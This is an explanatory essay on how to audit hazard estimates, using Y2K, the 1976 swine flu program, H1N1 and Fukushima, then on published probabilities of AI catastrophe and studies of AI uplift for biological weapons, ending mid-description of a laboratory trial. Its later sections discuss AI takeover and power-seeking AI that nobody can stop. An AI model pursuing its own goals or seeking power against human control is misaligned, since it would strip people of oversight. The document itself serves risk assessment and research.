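When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the assessor may have overstated the hazard, the precautions may have worked, or the danger may have been as great as claimed and people were lucky. A reviewer who wrongly assumes an overstatement may recommend removing the protection that kept people safe.

A harmless outcome alone does little to show whether the hazard was overstated, was reduced by precautions, or was real and remains. Suppose a town hears that it has a 50% chance of a serious flood this winter, buys pumps and stays dry. Before learning the outcome, a reviewer considers three explanations equally likely: the true chance of a flood was only 1%, it was 50% but the pumps cut it to 5%, or it was 50% and the pumps were useless. The probability of a dry winter under these explanations was 99%, 95% and 50%, so the reviewer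 should now give them probabilities of 41%, 39% and 20%.

Towns that bought no pumps are more informative. If one of them also stayed dry, the probability of an overstatement rises to 57%. If ten did, it rises above 99%, provided that the towns flood independently of one another.

The reviewer should also count near misses, such as nights when the river reached the top of its banks, and ask whether the pumps or chance prevented the damage. Finally, the reviewer should check whether the precautions could have had the claimed effect, since pumps that arrived in March, for example, could not have prevented flooding in January.

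### The year 2000 problem

Programmers had long saved space by storing years as two digits, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. American government and business spent about $100 billion on the problem, known as Y2K. Hundreds of faults appeared after midnight on January 1, 2000, but none caused serious disruption. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, judged the spending necessary. The committee had expected little disruption in the United States, but found the lack of it abroad "somewhat surprising" because many countries had done much less to prepare.

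The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a UN-backed body that coordinated the work, compared spending in 50 countries after adjusting for how many automated systems each had. Its index ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden, but the center saw no significant difference in outcomes between early and late starters. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, quotes the center's figures for three countries. Those figures use telephone lines as a rough measure of computer systems.

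| Country | Spending in 1999 | Telephone lines | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

Italy seems to have achieved the same result as the United States at half the cost. The real difference in spending was probably larger, since the table leaves out the years before 1999, when the United States did much of its work.

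But late starters had some advantages. Repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, but automated tools eventually cut that to a few cents. Multinational companies fixed their own foreign plants. Some countries set their computers' clocks back or ran equipment by hand.

The economist John Quiggin, who had doubted the danger in print before 2000, finds these explanations unconvincing. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2004) argues that Italy used computers everywhere and that countries with older machines should have had more trouble. He also asks why Australia didn't wait too, if late starters could borrow other people's work. That is a fair criticism of Australia's spending, but not every country could have waited, because somebody had to develop the tools.

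Quiggin also thinks the evidence was clear by mid-1999. The consultancy Gartner expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999 and the rest from January 2000 onward. Nobody reported a critical failure in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero. Even if the expected number for 1999 had been about three, there could still have been none by chance. That would imply five or six in 2000, far short of a general collapse. But the lack of reported failures in 1999 followed years of repairs, so it is better evidence against further spending than against the earlier work.

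The engineers who did the repairs had seen systems fail in tests. Martyn Thomas, who led Deloitte's international Y2K services, reports that when a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers forward to January 1, 2000, they shut the reactor down. British officials found that the date fault would have disabled the Rapier anti-aircraft missile. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, also believed that many critical systems would have failed without repairs. Thomas had sold such repairs, but he concedes that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat, and the test results don't depend on his opinion.

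One fault that the engineers missed did harm without causing an obvious breakdown. From January 2000, a computer system used by nine British hospitals miscalculated pregnant women's ages, and more than 150 women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. The mistake was discovered only when a health visitor noticed an unusual number of affected babies.

A list of alarming faults is weak evidence of how common they were. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates, of which about three would have gone wrong. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge University, reported in *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) that a survey of the university's departments and colleges found no fault that would have seriously harmed the university if ignored until January 2000. He published this on December 11, 1999, so the outcome could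 not have influenced him. In July 1998 he had put the chance of serious national disruption at about 5% and the chance of no measurable economic damage at 20%.

But manufacturers had already supplied patches for the university's most expensive equipment. The survey is therefore good evidence that much of the university's own checking was unnecessary, but weaker evidence that the manufacturers' repairs were.

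The forecasts for embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as elevators and pumps, were far too high. In late 1998 analysts predicted that 2 to 3% would fail. By the end of 1999, tests suggested that 0.001% would. With roughly 7 billion embedded systems then in use, the first rate implies 140 to 210 million failures and the second implies 70,000.

The verdict therefore depends on the type of system. Repairs probably prevented serious trouble in banking and payroll software, which used dates constantly. Chips turned out to pose little danger. Small businesses also turned out to be in little danger, and most could fix faults as they appeared, though they relied on banks and power companies that had prepared. Nobody can say how much of the $100 billion was wasted, and according to Slate, no agency had investigated by 2009.

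### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 a flu virus related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic infected recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs how this led the government to try to vaccinate every American.

| Date in 1976 | What officials knew | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 10 | One death, 13 sick recruits and up to 500 infected, all at one camp | Advisers support making vaccine and planning its use |
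| March 24 | No sign of spread beyond the camp | President Ford requests $135 million to vaccinate everyone |
| August 12 | No pandemic, and many health officials doubt that one is coming | Ford signs a law protecting manufacturers from liability |
| October 1 | Still no pandemic | Vaccination begins |
| December 16 | Some people have developed paralysis after vaccination | Vaccination stops |

Most of the advisers who met on March 10 put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. They didn't discuss these figures, which they regarded as personal judgments rather than scientific facts. David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), then wrote in a memorandum that widespread swine flu was "a strong possibility". On March 15 the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

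Mathews had treated a chance of at most about one in five as a certainty, overstating it by a factor of between five and fifty. He also assumed the virus would be as deadly as in 1918, although few of the advisers expected it to be severe and doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that had killed many victims.

The vaccine cannot explain why the pandemic never came. The outbreak at Fort Dix had ended more than seven months before the first public vaccinations, and only one later case, in Missouri, had no direct link to pigs. Either the risk was overstated or the country was lucky. If the advisers' private estimates were right, the chance of no pandemic was 80 to 98%, so the outcome gives little reason to think those estimates were too high. Officials clearly overstated the risk later, when they described it to the people who controlled the money.

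More than 40 million people received the vaccine in 11 weeks, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. Later studies found about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 cases in total.

One adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked what evidence would make the government store the vaccine instead of using it. No one at the meeting answered him. Suppose the chance of a pandemic was 10% in March and, if one was coming, there was a 75% chance that an outbreak would appear somewhere by October. If none had appeared by then, the chance of a pandemic would have fallen to 2.7%.

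CDC staff had rejected storing the vaccine because people need two weeks to develop immunity, and air travelers could spread the virus across the country sooner. This objection was serious, and storage would also have saved little money, since $100 million of the planned $134 million was for the vaccine itself. But storage would have avoided most of the injuries, and officials could have made the vaccine in March and waited until October to decide whether to use it.

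### The H1N1 pandemic of 2009

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of a new H1N1 flu in June 2009, describing its severity as moderate. Many governments followed plans they had written for a much deadlier virus. When most cases proved mild, critics accused WHO of exaggeration. Inside Story reported that two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, said WHO had changed its definition of a pandemic shortly before the declaration, so that a virus no longer had to be completely new or cause severe disease. The two doctors blamed rigid planning, while other critics suspected the influence of vaccine manufacturers.

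WHO's review committee reported in 2011. Its chairman was Harvey Fineberg, who had helped write the history of the 1976 program. The committee found no evidence of malfeasance, but criticized WHO for lacking a consistent measure of severity and for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret. It also concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic.

Vaccination doesn't explain why the pandemic was mild. In the United States, large supplies of the vaccine arrived only around the peak of the autumn wave. About 12,500 Americans died, and CDC later estimated that the vaccine prevented roughly 200 to 500 more deaths, so without it the toll would have been at most 4% higher.

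The low official death count also made the hazard look more overstated than it was. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide, but researchers who allowed for untested patients estimated about 280,000 in the first year (range roughly 150,000 to 575,000). A reviewer who used the confirmed count would have understated the death toll by a factor of about 15. Even so, most governments had prepared for a more severe virus, and they could have learned sooner that this one was milder if they had used a separate scale for severity.

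### The tsunami height at Fukushima

Before 2011, the lack of a disastrous tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant seemed to support low estimates of the danger. In the 1960s, the plant's designers assumed a maximum tsunami height of 3.1 meters, the level at a nearby port after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. The owner, TEPCO, raised the estimate to 5.7 meters in 2002 and 6.1 meters in 2009. On March 11, 2011, water up to about 15 meters high flooded the site, and three reactor cores melted.

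The original height was based on a short record. If a hazard is constant, the highest wave in any 80 years is as likely to come in the first 40 as in the last 40. A plant built to withstand the highest wave of the past 40 years therefore has a 50% chance of facing a higher one in the next 40. With a 400-year record, the chance would be 9%.

Geologists had much older evidence. A tsunami in 869 had left sand several kilometers inland on the Sendai plain, north of the plant, and researchers had published studies of it by 1990. In 2009 the geologist Yukinobu Okamura urged a government panel reviewing the plant to take that tsunami into account. TEPCO used it to calculate a height of about 9 meters, but postponed improvements while seeking more research.

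A second warning came from the government headquarters that assesses the Nankai Trough. In 2002 it estimated a 20% chance within 30 years of an earthquake causing a very large tsunami somewhere along the trench off northeastern Japan, and about a 6% chance for any particular stretch. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers modeled such an earthquake off Fukushima and calculated a tsunami height of 15.7 meters, well above the reactor buildings' ground level of 10 meters above the sea.

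At a meeting that July, engineers told managers that a seawall might cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build. Sakae Muto, an executive, decided to ask a civil engineering society to study the method further. A reviewer should check whether the lower figure also had a technical reason, as with the budget remark in the Nankai minutes.

TEPCO did have a tsunami hazard assessment before the Fukushima accident, but the government's earthquake research headquarters, which issued it, had low confidence in its probability estimate. Japanese courts later acquitted the executives, finding that the assessment wasn't reliable enough to have required them to stop the plant. The parliamentary inquiry was harsher and called the accident man-made.

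Proving criminal guilt requires stronger evidence than a safety estimate does. The 2002 assessment's 6% chance in 30 years is about 1 in 500 a year. Someone who gave the assessment only a one-in-ten chance of being right should still have put the danger at about 1 in 5,000 a year. If such a wave would destroy a reactor's cooling, this risk alone was twice the common safety benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year for serious core damage. TEPCO's estimate was therefore too low on the evidence it had. The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake, stood almost 15 meters above the sea and shut down safely.

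### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

Officials sometimes resist warning the public because they fear that a false alarm will make people ignore the next one. Tornado warnings are a good test of this because about three-quarters of American ones are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used differences in false-alarm rates across the United States to explain how many people tornadoes killed and injured from 1986 to 2004. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher.

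That suggests that false alarms cause deaths, but the analysis used casualty data and did not observe how people responded to warnings. Later surveys conflict. In one, people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, even though the actual false alarm rate did not predict their estimates of it. In four later surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states, the actual rate did not predict whether people acted, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

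False alarms may do some harm, but issuing fewer warnings could do more harm. After the weather service installed better radar, the share of tornadoes with a warning rose from 35% to 60% and expected deaths fell by 45%. But people receive tornado warnings repeatedly and act on them within minutes, so these results are weak evidence about how the public would respond to another pandemic warning years after those of 1976 or 2009.

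### How to report a result with several possible causes

An auditor should give a probability for each plausible cause and say which evidence supports it. If the probabilities differ between parts of the hazard, as with banking software and embedded chips, the auditor should report each part separately. Separating the experts' estimate from how officials presented it also helps. An auditor of the 1976 program could reject the claim that vaccination prevented a pandemic, accept that the advisers' estimate of 2 to 20% may have been reasonable, and call Mathews's "will" an overstatement.

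The auditor should also say what further evidence would help. Before 2000, for example, a company could have left copies of a few programs unrepaired, choosing ones whose failure would do no harm, and checked whether they still worked after midnight on 1 January. That would have shown how often the repairs mattered. Where a failure could kill people, an auditor may have to rely on simulations and near misses.

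The recommendation should account for every plausible cause, including the less likely ones. In the example of the town with pumps, overstatement was the most likely explanation after the dry winter, at 41%, but there was a 59% chance that the flood risk really had been 50%. If conditions are the same next winter, the chance of a flood is about 30% without the pumps and 13% with them. An auditor who reported only that the hazard was "probably overstated" would be wrong, because the chance of overstatement is less than half, and the town might sell its pumps as a result.

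## Checking probabilities of catastrophe from AI

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so every published probability of one rests on judgment. Researchers gather these judgments in surveys and forecasting tournaments. A few people derive a probability step by step from an argument, and others simply state one in an interview or lecture. A reviewer can apply many of the checks described earlier to these figures, but can't compare them with past events.

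### Where the figures come from

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, 15% of those contacted. The researchers asked 1,321 of them how likely AI was to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16%. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0 to 70%.

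In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were either experts in fields such as AI and nuclear war or superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. They exchanged arguments in teams for four months. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy, so the organizers rewarded good arguments and accurate guesses about what other participants would say. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much.

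The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a newer panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their answers for two cases. In one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the other it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The table combines these answers with the tournament results published by Rose Hadshar and the organizers.

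| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 12% |
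| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 10% |

Individual researchers have given much higher figures. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) lists several in its notes. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments do not regulate AI and companies do not slow down together.

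In November 2026 Paul Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). Christiano helped invent the standard method of training chatbots from human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody can stop them. He said any figure would be a subjective opinion, but in September he had put the chance at 4% within one year and 15% within three (Infobae, *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto*, 2026).

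### Different events and dropped conditions

Much of the apparent disagreement between estimates disappears once a reviewer writes down the event, the deadline and any condition attached to each estimate. For example, an AI takeover need not kill anyone. The survey question covers disempowerment as well as extinction, and AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's lead author, says it is unclear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. A newspaper that reports "a 5% chance of extinction" may therefore be overstating the severity of the outcome the researchers had in mind.

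The meaning of "catastrophic" varies even more, so two very different estimates could both be right. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, where catastrophic meant harms such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The institute's 2026 panel put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1%, even if progress is rapid.

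A conditional probability is misleading when people quote it without its condition, just as the upper bounds in chemical assessments became misleading once somebody dropped the label. Anyone quoting the panel's 10% should add that it assumes rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP* reports that an earlier wave of the panel gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%. If the risk in the middle case lies between the risks in the other two, the overall probability is between 4 and 8%. This range is rough, because a commenter argued that the organizers had misread the answers about the speed of progress.

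Christiano's most quoted figure is also conditional. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he puts the odds of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He expects them to be more careful than that, but still considers the remaining risk exceptionally high.

His September figures are at least consistent. A constant 4% a year would give 11.5% over three years, so his 15% implies he expected the annual risk to grow. By November he had raised his probability that AI progress would keep accelerating from 50% to about two-thirds. Even if a takeover could happen only if progress kept accelerating, this change alone would raise his 15% only to 20%. Most people would call either figure high, so the November warning does not necessarily mean his estimate had jumped.

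### Who answered

If the 85% of researchers who ignored the survey all thought the risk was negligible, the true median would be close to zero. AI Impacts gives good reasons to doubt that they all thought so. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. People who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median estimate of 5%, and that result cannot have come from people who were already deeply worried about AI.

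The 5% figure is less informative because many of the survey's respondents had hardly considered the question. Only about 10% described the subject as a particular interest. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also support work on AI risk, paid for the survey. That is a reason to check the sampling, and Grace and colleagues have published the anonymized data.

A self-selected group can give a very different answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event on the subject, asked nearly the same question before it began, put the risk at about 50%. The institute once deliberately recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the skeptics. An average across both groups would reflect only how many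 of each the organizers had invited.

The tournament had its own selection problems. A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quotes its finding that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This difference would tend to raise the experts' figure. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The superforecaster Peter McCluskey, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise in his part of the tournament and found that many superforecasters dismissed recent progress as hype, which would tend to lower the superforecasters' figure.

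The choice between the survey's mean and median also matters, because the mean, 16%, is about three times the median. Readers of a report that quotes only one of them won't see this difference. A reviewer who trusts every respondent equally should use the mean, for the same reason that an expected value is the right figure for a chemical. But the top 5% of respondents gave answers of 70% or more, which contribute at least 3.5 of those 16 percentage points. A reviewer who thinks these extreme answers are careless will prefer a figure nearer the median.

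### 241 answers that are not independent

In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the survey question, word for word. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. Someone could present this as overwhelming agreement.

The earlier advice to trace each claim to its source also applies to the answers from the 241 models. The models learned from text that includes the published polls, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, modified by how companies trained the models. If so, the answers add almost no evidence beyond the polls.

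More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This may be because more capable models estimate a higher risk, but Kauk treats price as an imperfect proxy for capability, and the models' training data may also differ. He suggests training a model without published estimates and asking it again, which would separate the two explanations.

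People can also repeat poll results. An AI researcher who has read that colleagues put the probability of catastrophe at 5% may give the same figure, and the next survey will count it as another independent opinion.

### Percentages, odds and inconsistent answers

In the most worrying test of these figures, part of the tournament research, the institute asked members of the public with college degrees how likely AI was to cause extinction. Some saw examples of low probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their answers were lower by a factor of almost a million than those of people asked in the ordinary way.

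Because the organizers introduced the odds and the examples together, nobody knows which caused the drop. To find out, one commenter on the tournament announcement proposed pairing percentages with examples of rare events, and odds with examples of common ones, such as a coin toss. An institute employee replied that experts and superforecasters would probably shift less than the public. That is plausible, but a shift a thousand times smaller than the public's would still change their estimates by a factor of about a thousand.

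AI Impacts doubts that researchers who say 5% mean something tiny. Someone whose real guess was 0.0001% would round it to 0 or 1%, and many respondents gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain as rounding from almost nothing. Researchers who had thought most about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher answers. This argument addresses rounding better than it addresses the possibility that people have no settled number and give whatever the format suggests, as the graduates seem to have done. According to the FAQ, only one experiment has found such a large effect, so repeating it with AI researchers would be cheap and valuable.

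The survey answers also conflict with one another. Some respondents were asked a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. This outcome cannot be more likely than extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way, but the median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question. Respondents also expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 but not to be able to do every job until 2116, even though jobs consist of tasks.

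Their revisions are odd too. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Yet the median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, as it had been in 2016, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. One could argue that earlier AI is no more dangerous. Many people may also say "5%" when they mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about".

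### The forecasting record so far

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Several were about AI, including four about how well it would do on particular tests. One of the four was whether an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given the actual results on these four tests an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had given the gold medal result a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%.

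A reviewer who had trusted both groups equally about the speed of AI should favor the experts by about 72 to 28 after one result like that. Treating the four questions as separate evidence would overstate the case for the experts, because the same advance in language models lay behind most of them. The experts also expected faster progress in green technology than the superforecasters did, and that made them less accurate there. Hydrogen made with renewable power cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had forecast $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Over all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

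In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. The data therefore do not support the conclusion that people who were right about progress are also right about catastrophe.

A follow-up survey partly explains why. The organizers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labor, had arrived by 2070. Superforecasters raised their probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Sharing this assumption narrowed the gap only from ninefold to sixfold. Most of the disagreement was about what such systems would do and whether people could control them.

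In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found the same pattern in podcast interviews. They used language models to break down the arguments of optimists and pessimists about existential risk. The two sides seldom disputed current facts but disagreed about forecasts and causes, such as whether people could recover from a failure. The study covers guests on a single podcast, but its findings may explain why another impressive benchmark result persuades so few people.

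Fast progress is still evidence of greater risk. The 2026 panel's median estimate was five times higher for rapid progress than for slow, and forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare. People who gave a low estimate because they expected AI to advance slowly should have raised it by now, but the Olympiad is much weaker evidence against a low estimate based on confidence in human control.

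### Multi-step arguments

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the danger from power-seeking AI into steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened. Hadshar lists the first four, all by 2070. The last row is the probability needed to reach 5%, which Hadshar gives as Carlsmith's figure for existential catastrophe.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% |
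| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The damage grows into an existential catastrophe | 37% |

Multiplying the first four values gives 14%. Small errors in every row compound into a large one, as with stacked safety margins. The true product is 2% if each value is 1.2 times too high, and 12% if each is 1.2 times too low. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that reviewers who filled in the same steps reached different totals, and gives Carlsmith's final estimate as over 10%.

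Splitting an argument into steps can make the estimated probability of catastrophe too low if the assessor forgets that each step's probability should assume the earlier steps have happened. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that each of five steps has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying the five gives 3%. The right answer is about 30%, the average of 59% if AI is hard to control and nearly 0% if it is easy. Once the first steps have happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the later steps are more likely than 50%. The product also leaves out every other route to catastrophe, such as people using AI to make weapons.

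The product can be too high if the argument skips a step. For example, if there is an even chance that an early accident would frighten governments into stopping the dangerous systems, and none of the five rows allows for it, the product is twice what it should be. A vivid story can also make each step sound more convincing. A reviewer can ask two people to separately divide the same danger into steps, then compare their products.

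The steps also help to separate AI progress from danger. A reviewer who thinks that progress has settled Carlsmith's first two steps can set both to 100%, which raises the overall estimate from 5% to just under 10%. Any further increase requires evidence about the last three rows.

### Checks that nobody can run

A hindcast is impossible because no AI catastrophe has happened. Pooling data from many places shortened the wait to test earthquake forecasts, but it can't help here because there is only one world. Comparing prepared and unprepared countries, as auditors did after the year 2000, also fails because an AI takeover in one country would threaten the rest.

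Waiting will not do much to show which estimates are right either. If humanity survives to 2100, someone who had considered the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% equally credible should favor the lower figure by only 50.7 to 49.3. If humanity does not survive, no one will be left to check. After three years without a catastrophe, someone who had considered Christiano's 15% and a negligible risk equally credible should favor the negligible risk by 54 to 46. The same comparison with Williams's 70% would give 77 to 23, but only if governments had not regulated AI and companies had not slowed down, because his figure assumed neither would happen.

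Ordinary forecasting scores cannot reveal that someone has exaggerated a rare risk. A common method penalizes forecasters by the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 0.38%, a forecaster who says 3% receives an average penalty only 0.0007 higher than one who says 0.38%. Saying 60% when the true probability is 50% adds 0.01, about 15 times as much. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every remote danger eightfold and still have an excellent record.

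### Are the figures good enough for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar events, as car insurers do, or by working from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroids. Neither method is available for extinction by AI, so in their view the published numbers are personal opinions that look more precise than they are. They recommend that governments choose policies that make sense over a wide range of beliefs about the risk.

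David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks the risks are exaggerated. In Pierson and Gibert's interview *David Thorstad*, he says that existential risk is not very high and that the arguments for it lack the kind of evidence that supports work on malaria or poverty. He has also argued against the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself to a superhuman level. That argument looks weaker now that AI progress has outpaced 2022 forecasts, but the claim that capable AI would lead to catastrophe still rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence.

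Thorstad also disputes how much good reducing the risk would do. If every century brings the same chance of extinction, removing this century's risk completely adds, on average, one century to humanity's future, whether that chance is 1% or 20%. The benefit is astronomical only if the risk later falls close to zero and stays there, which he considers speculative. People worried about AI can reply that the danger comes with a single transition and would then pass. They can also make their case without counting future generations, since a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people already alive.

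The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government cannot avoid guessing. AI Impacts argues that every policy is a bet on the future, and that the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess. It also recommends treating the survey results as rough estimates that need closer study, which is close to what the critics want.

The break-even formula reveals that unstated guess. A US safety program that cost $1 billion a year and removed 1% of the yearly risk of extinction from AI would break even if that risk were about 1 in 34,000. This counts only the 340 million Americans alive now and values each life at $10 million. A government that rejects the program because the probability is unknown is acting as if the risk were lower than that, or as if the program would not work.

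Spread evenly until 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year and the experts' 3% is about 1 in 2,600. Either figure would justify the program, so the disagreement between the two groups would not affect the decision. The estimate from the graduates who answered in odds would not justify it. The assumed 1% reduction matters as much as the probability, but estimates of it are harder to find. If the true reduction were 0.1%, the experts' figure would still justify the program, but the superforecasters' would not.

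## Checking claims about particular dangers from AI

A claim about one route to harm is easier to test than an overall probability of catastrophe, because an experiment can show within months whether AI helps with a particular step. But "AI can help terrorists make biological weapons" is too vague to test, because it would be true whether a chatbot saved an expert an afternoon of work or enabled a beginner to start an epidemic.

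Before checking a claim about a particular danger from AI, a reviewer should specify who would do the harm, what AI would help them do, what they could do without it, how to measure success, and which models the claim is about. The table shows how *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) specified these points for a trial with 153 volunteers.

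| What to name | Choice in the trial |
|---|---|
| Actor | People with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience |
| Task | Three laboratory tasks involved in making a virus |
| Comparison | The same tasks with the internet but no AI |
| Measure | Share of people who finish all three within eight weeks |
| Date | Leading models of June to August 2025 |

Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with other tools. Alarming demonstrations most often leave out this comparison. If 30% of people succeed with AI and 28% succeed with a search engine, the uplift is only two percentage points, even if the 30% looks frightening by itself.

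### Early warnings and early null results

In 2023 Emily Soice and colleagues at MIT had students without scientific training question chatbots for an hour about how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named candidate viruses and described ways to obtain them. No comparison group used a search engine for the same task, so the exercise showed that chatbots would discuss the subject but not that they helped more than a search engine would have.

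A RAND study by Christopher Mouton and colleagues (2024) had teams of researchers play attackers planning a biological attack, some with a chatbot and some without. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the result as little appreciable difference between the two groups. But the chatbots still had their safeguards, and refusals held some teams back.

OpenAI reduced that problem in its own 2024 study by giving biologists a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, 50 experts scored 0.88 points higher with the model than without it, and 50 students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

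These studies were fair evidence that the models of 2023 added little to a written plan, but they soon became a poor guide to newer models. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices on eight sets of desk-based problems, some taking up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

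### A trial in a real laboratory

Answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 volunteers to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most of the volunteers were undergraduates. They worked in four-hour sessions for eight weeks, with a list of goals but no instructions. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

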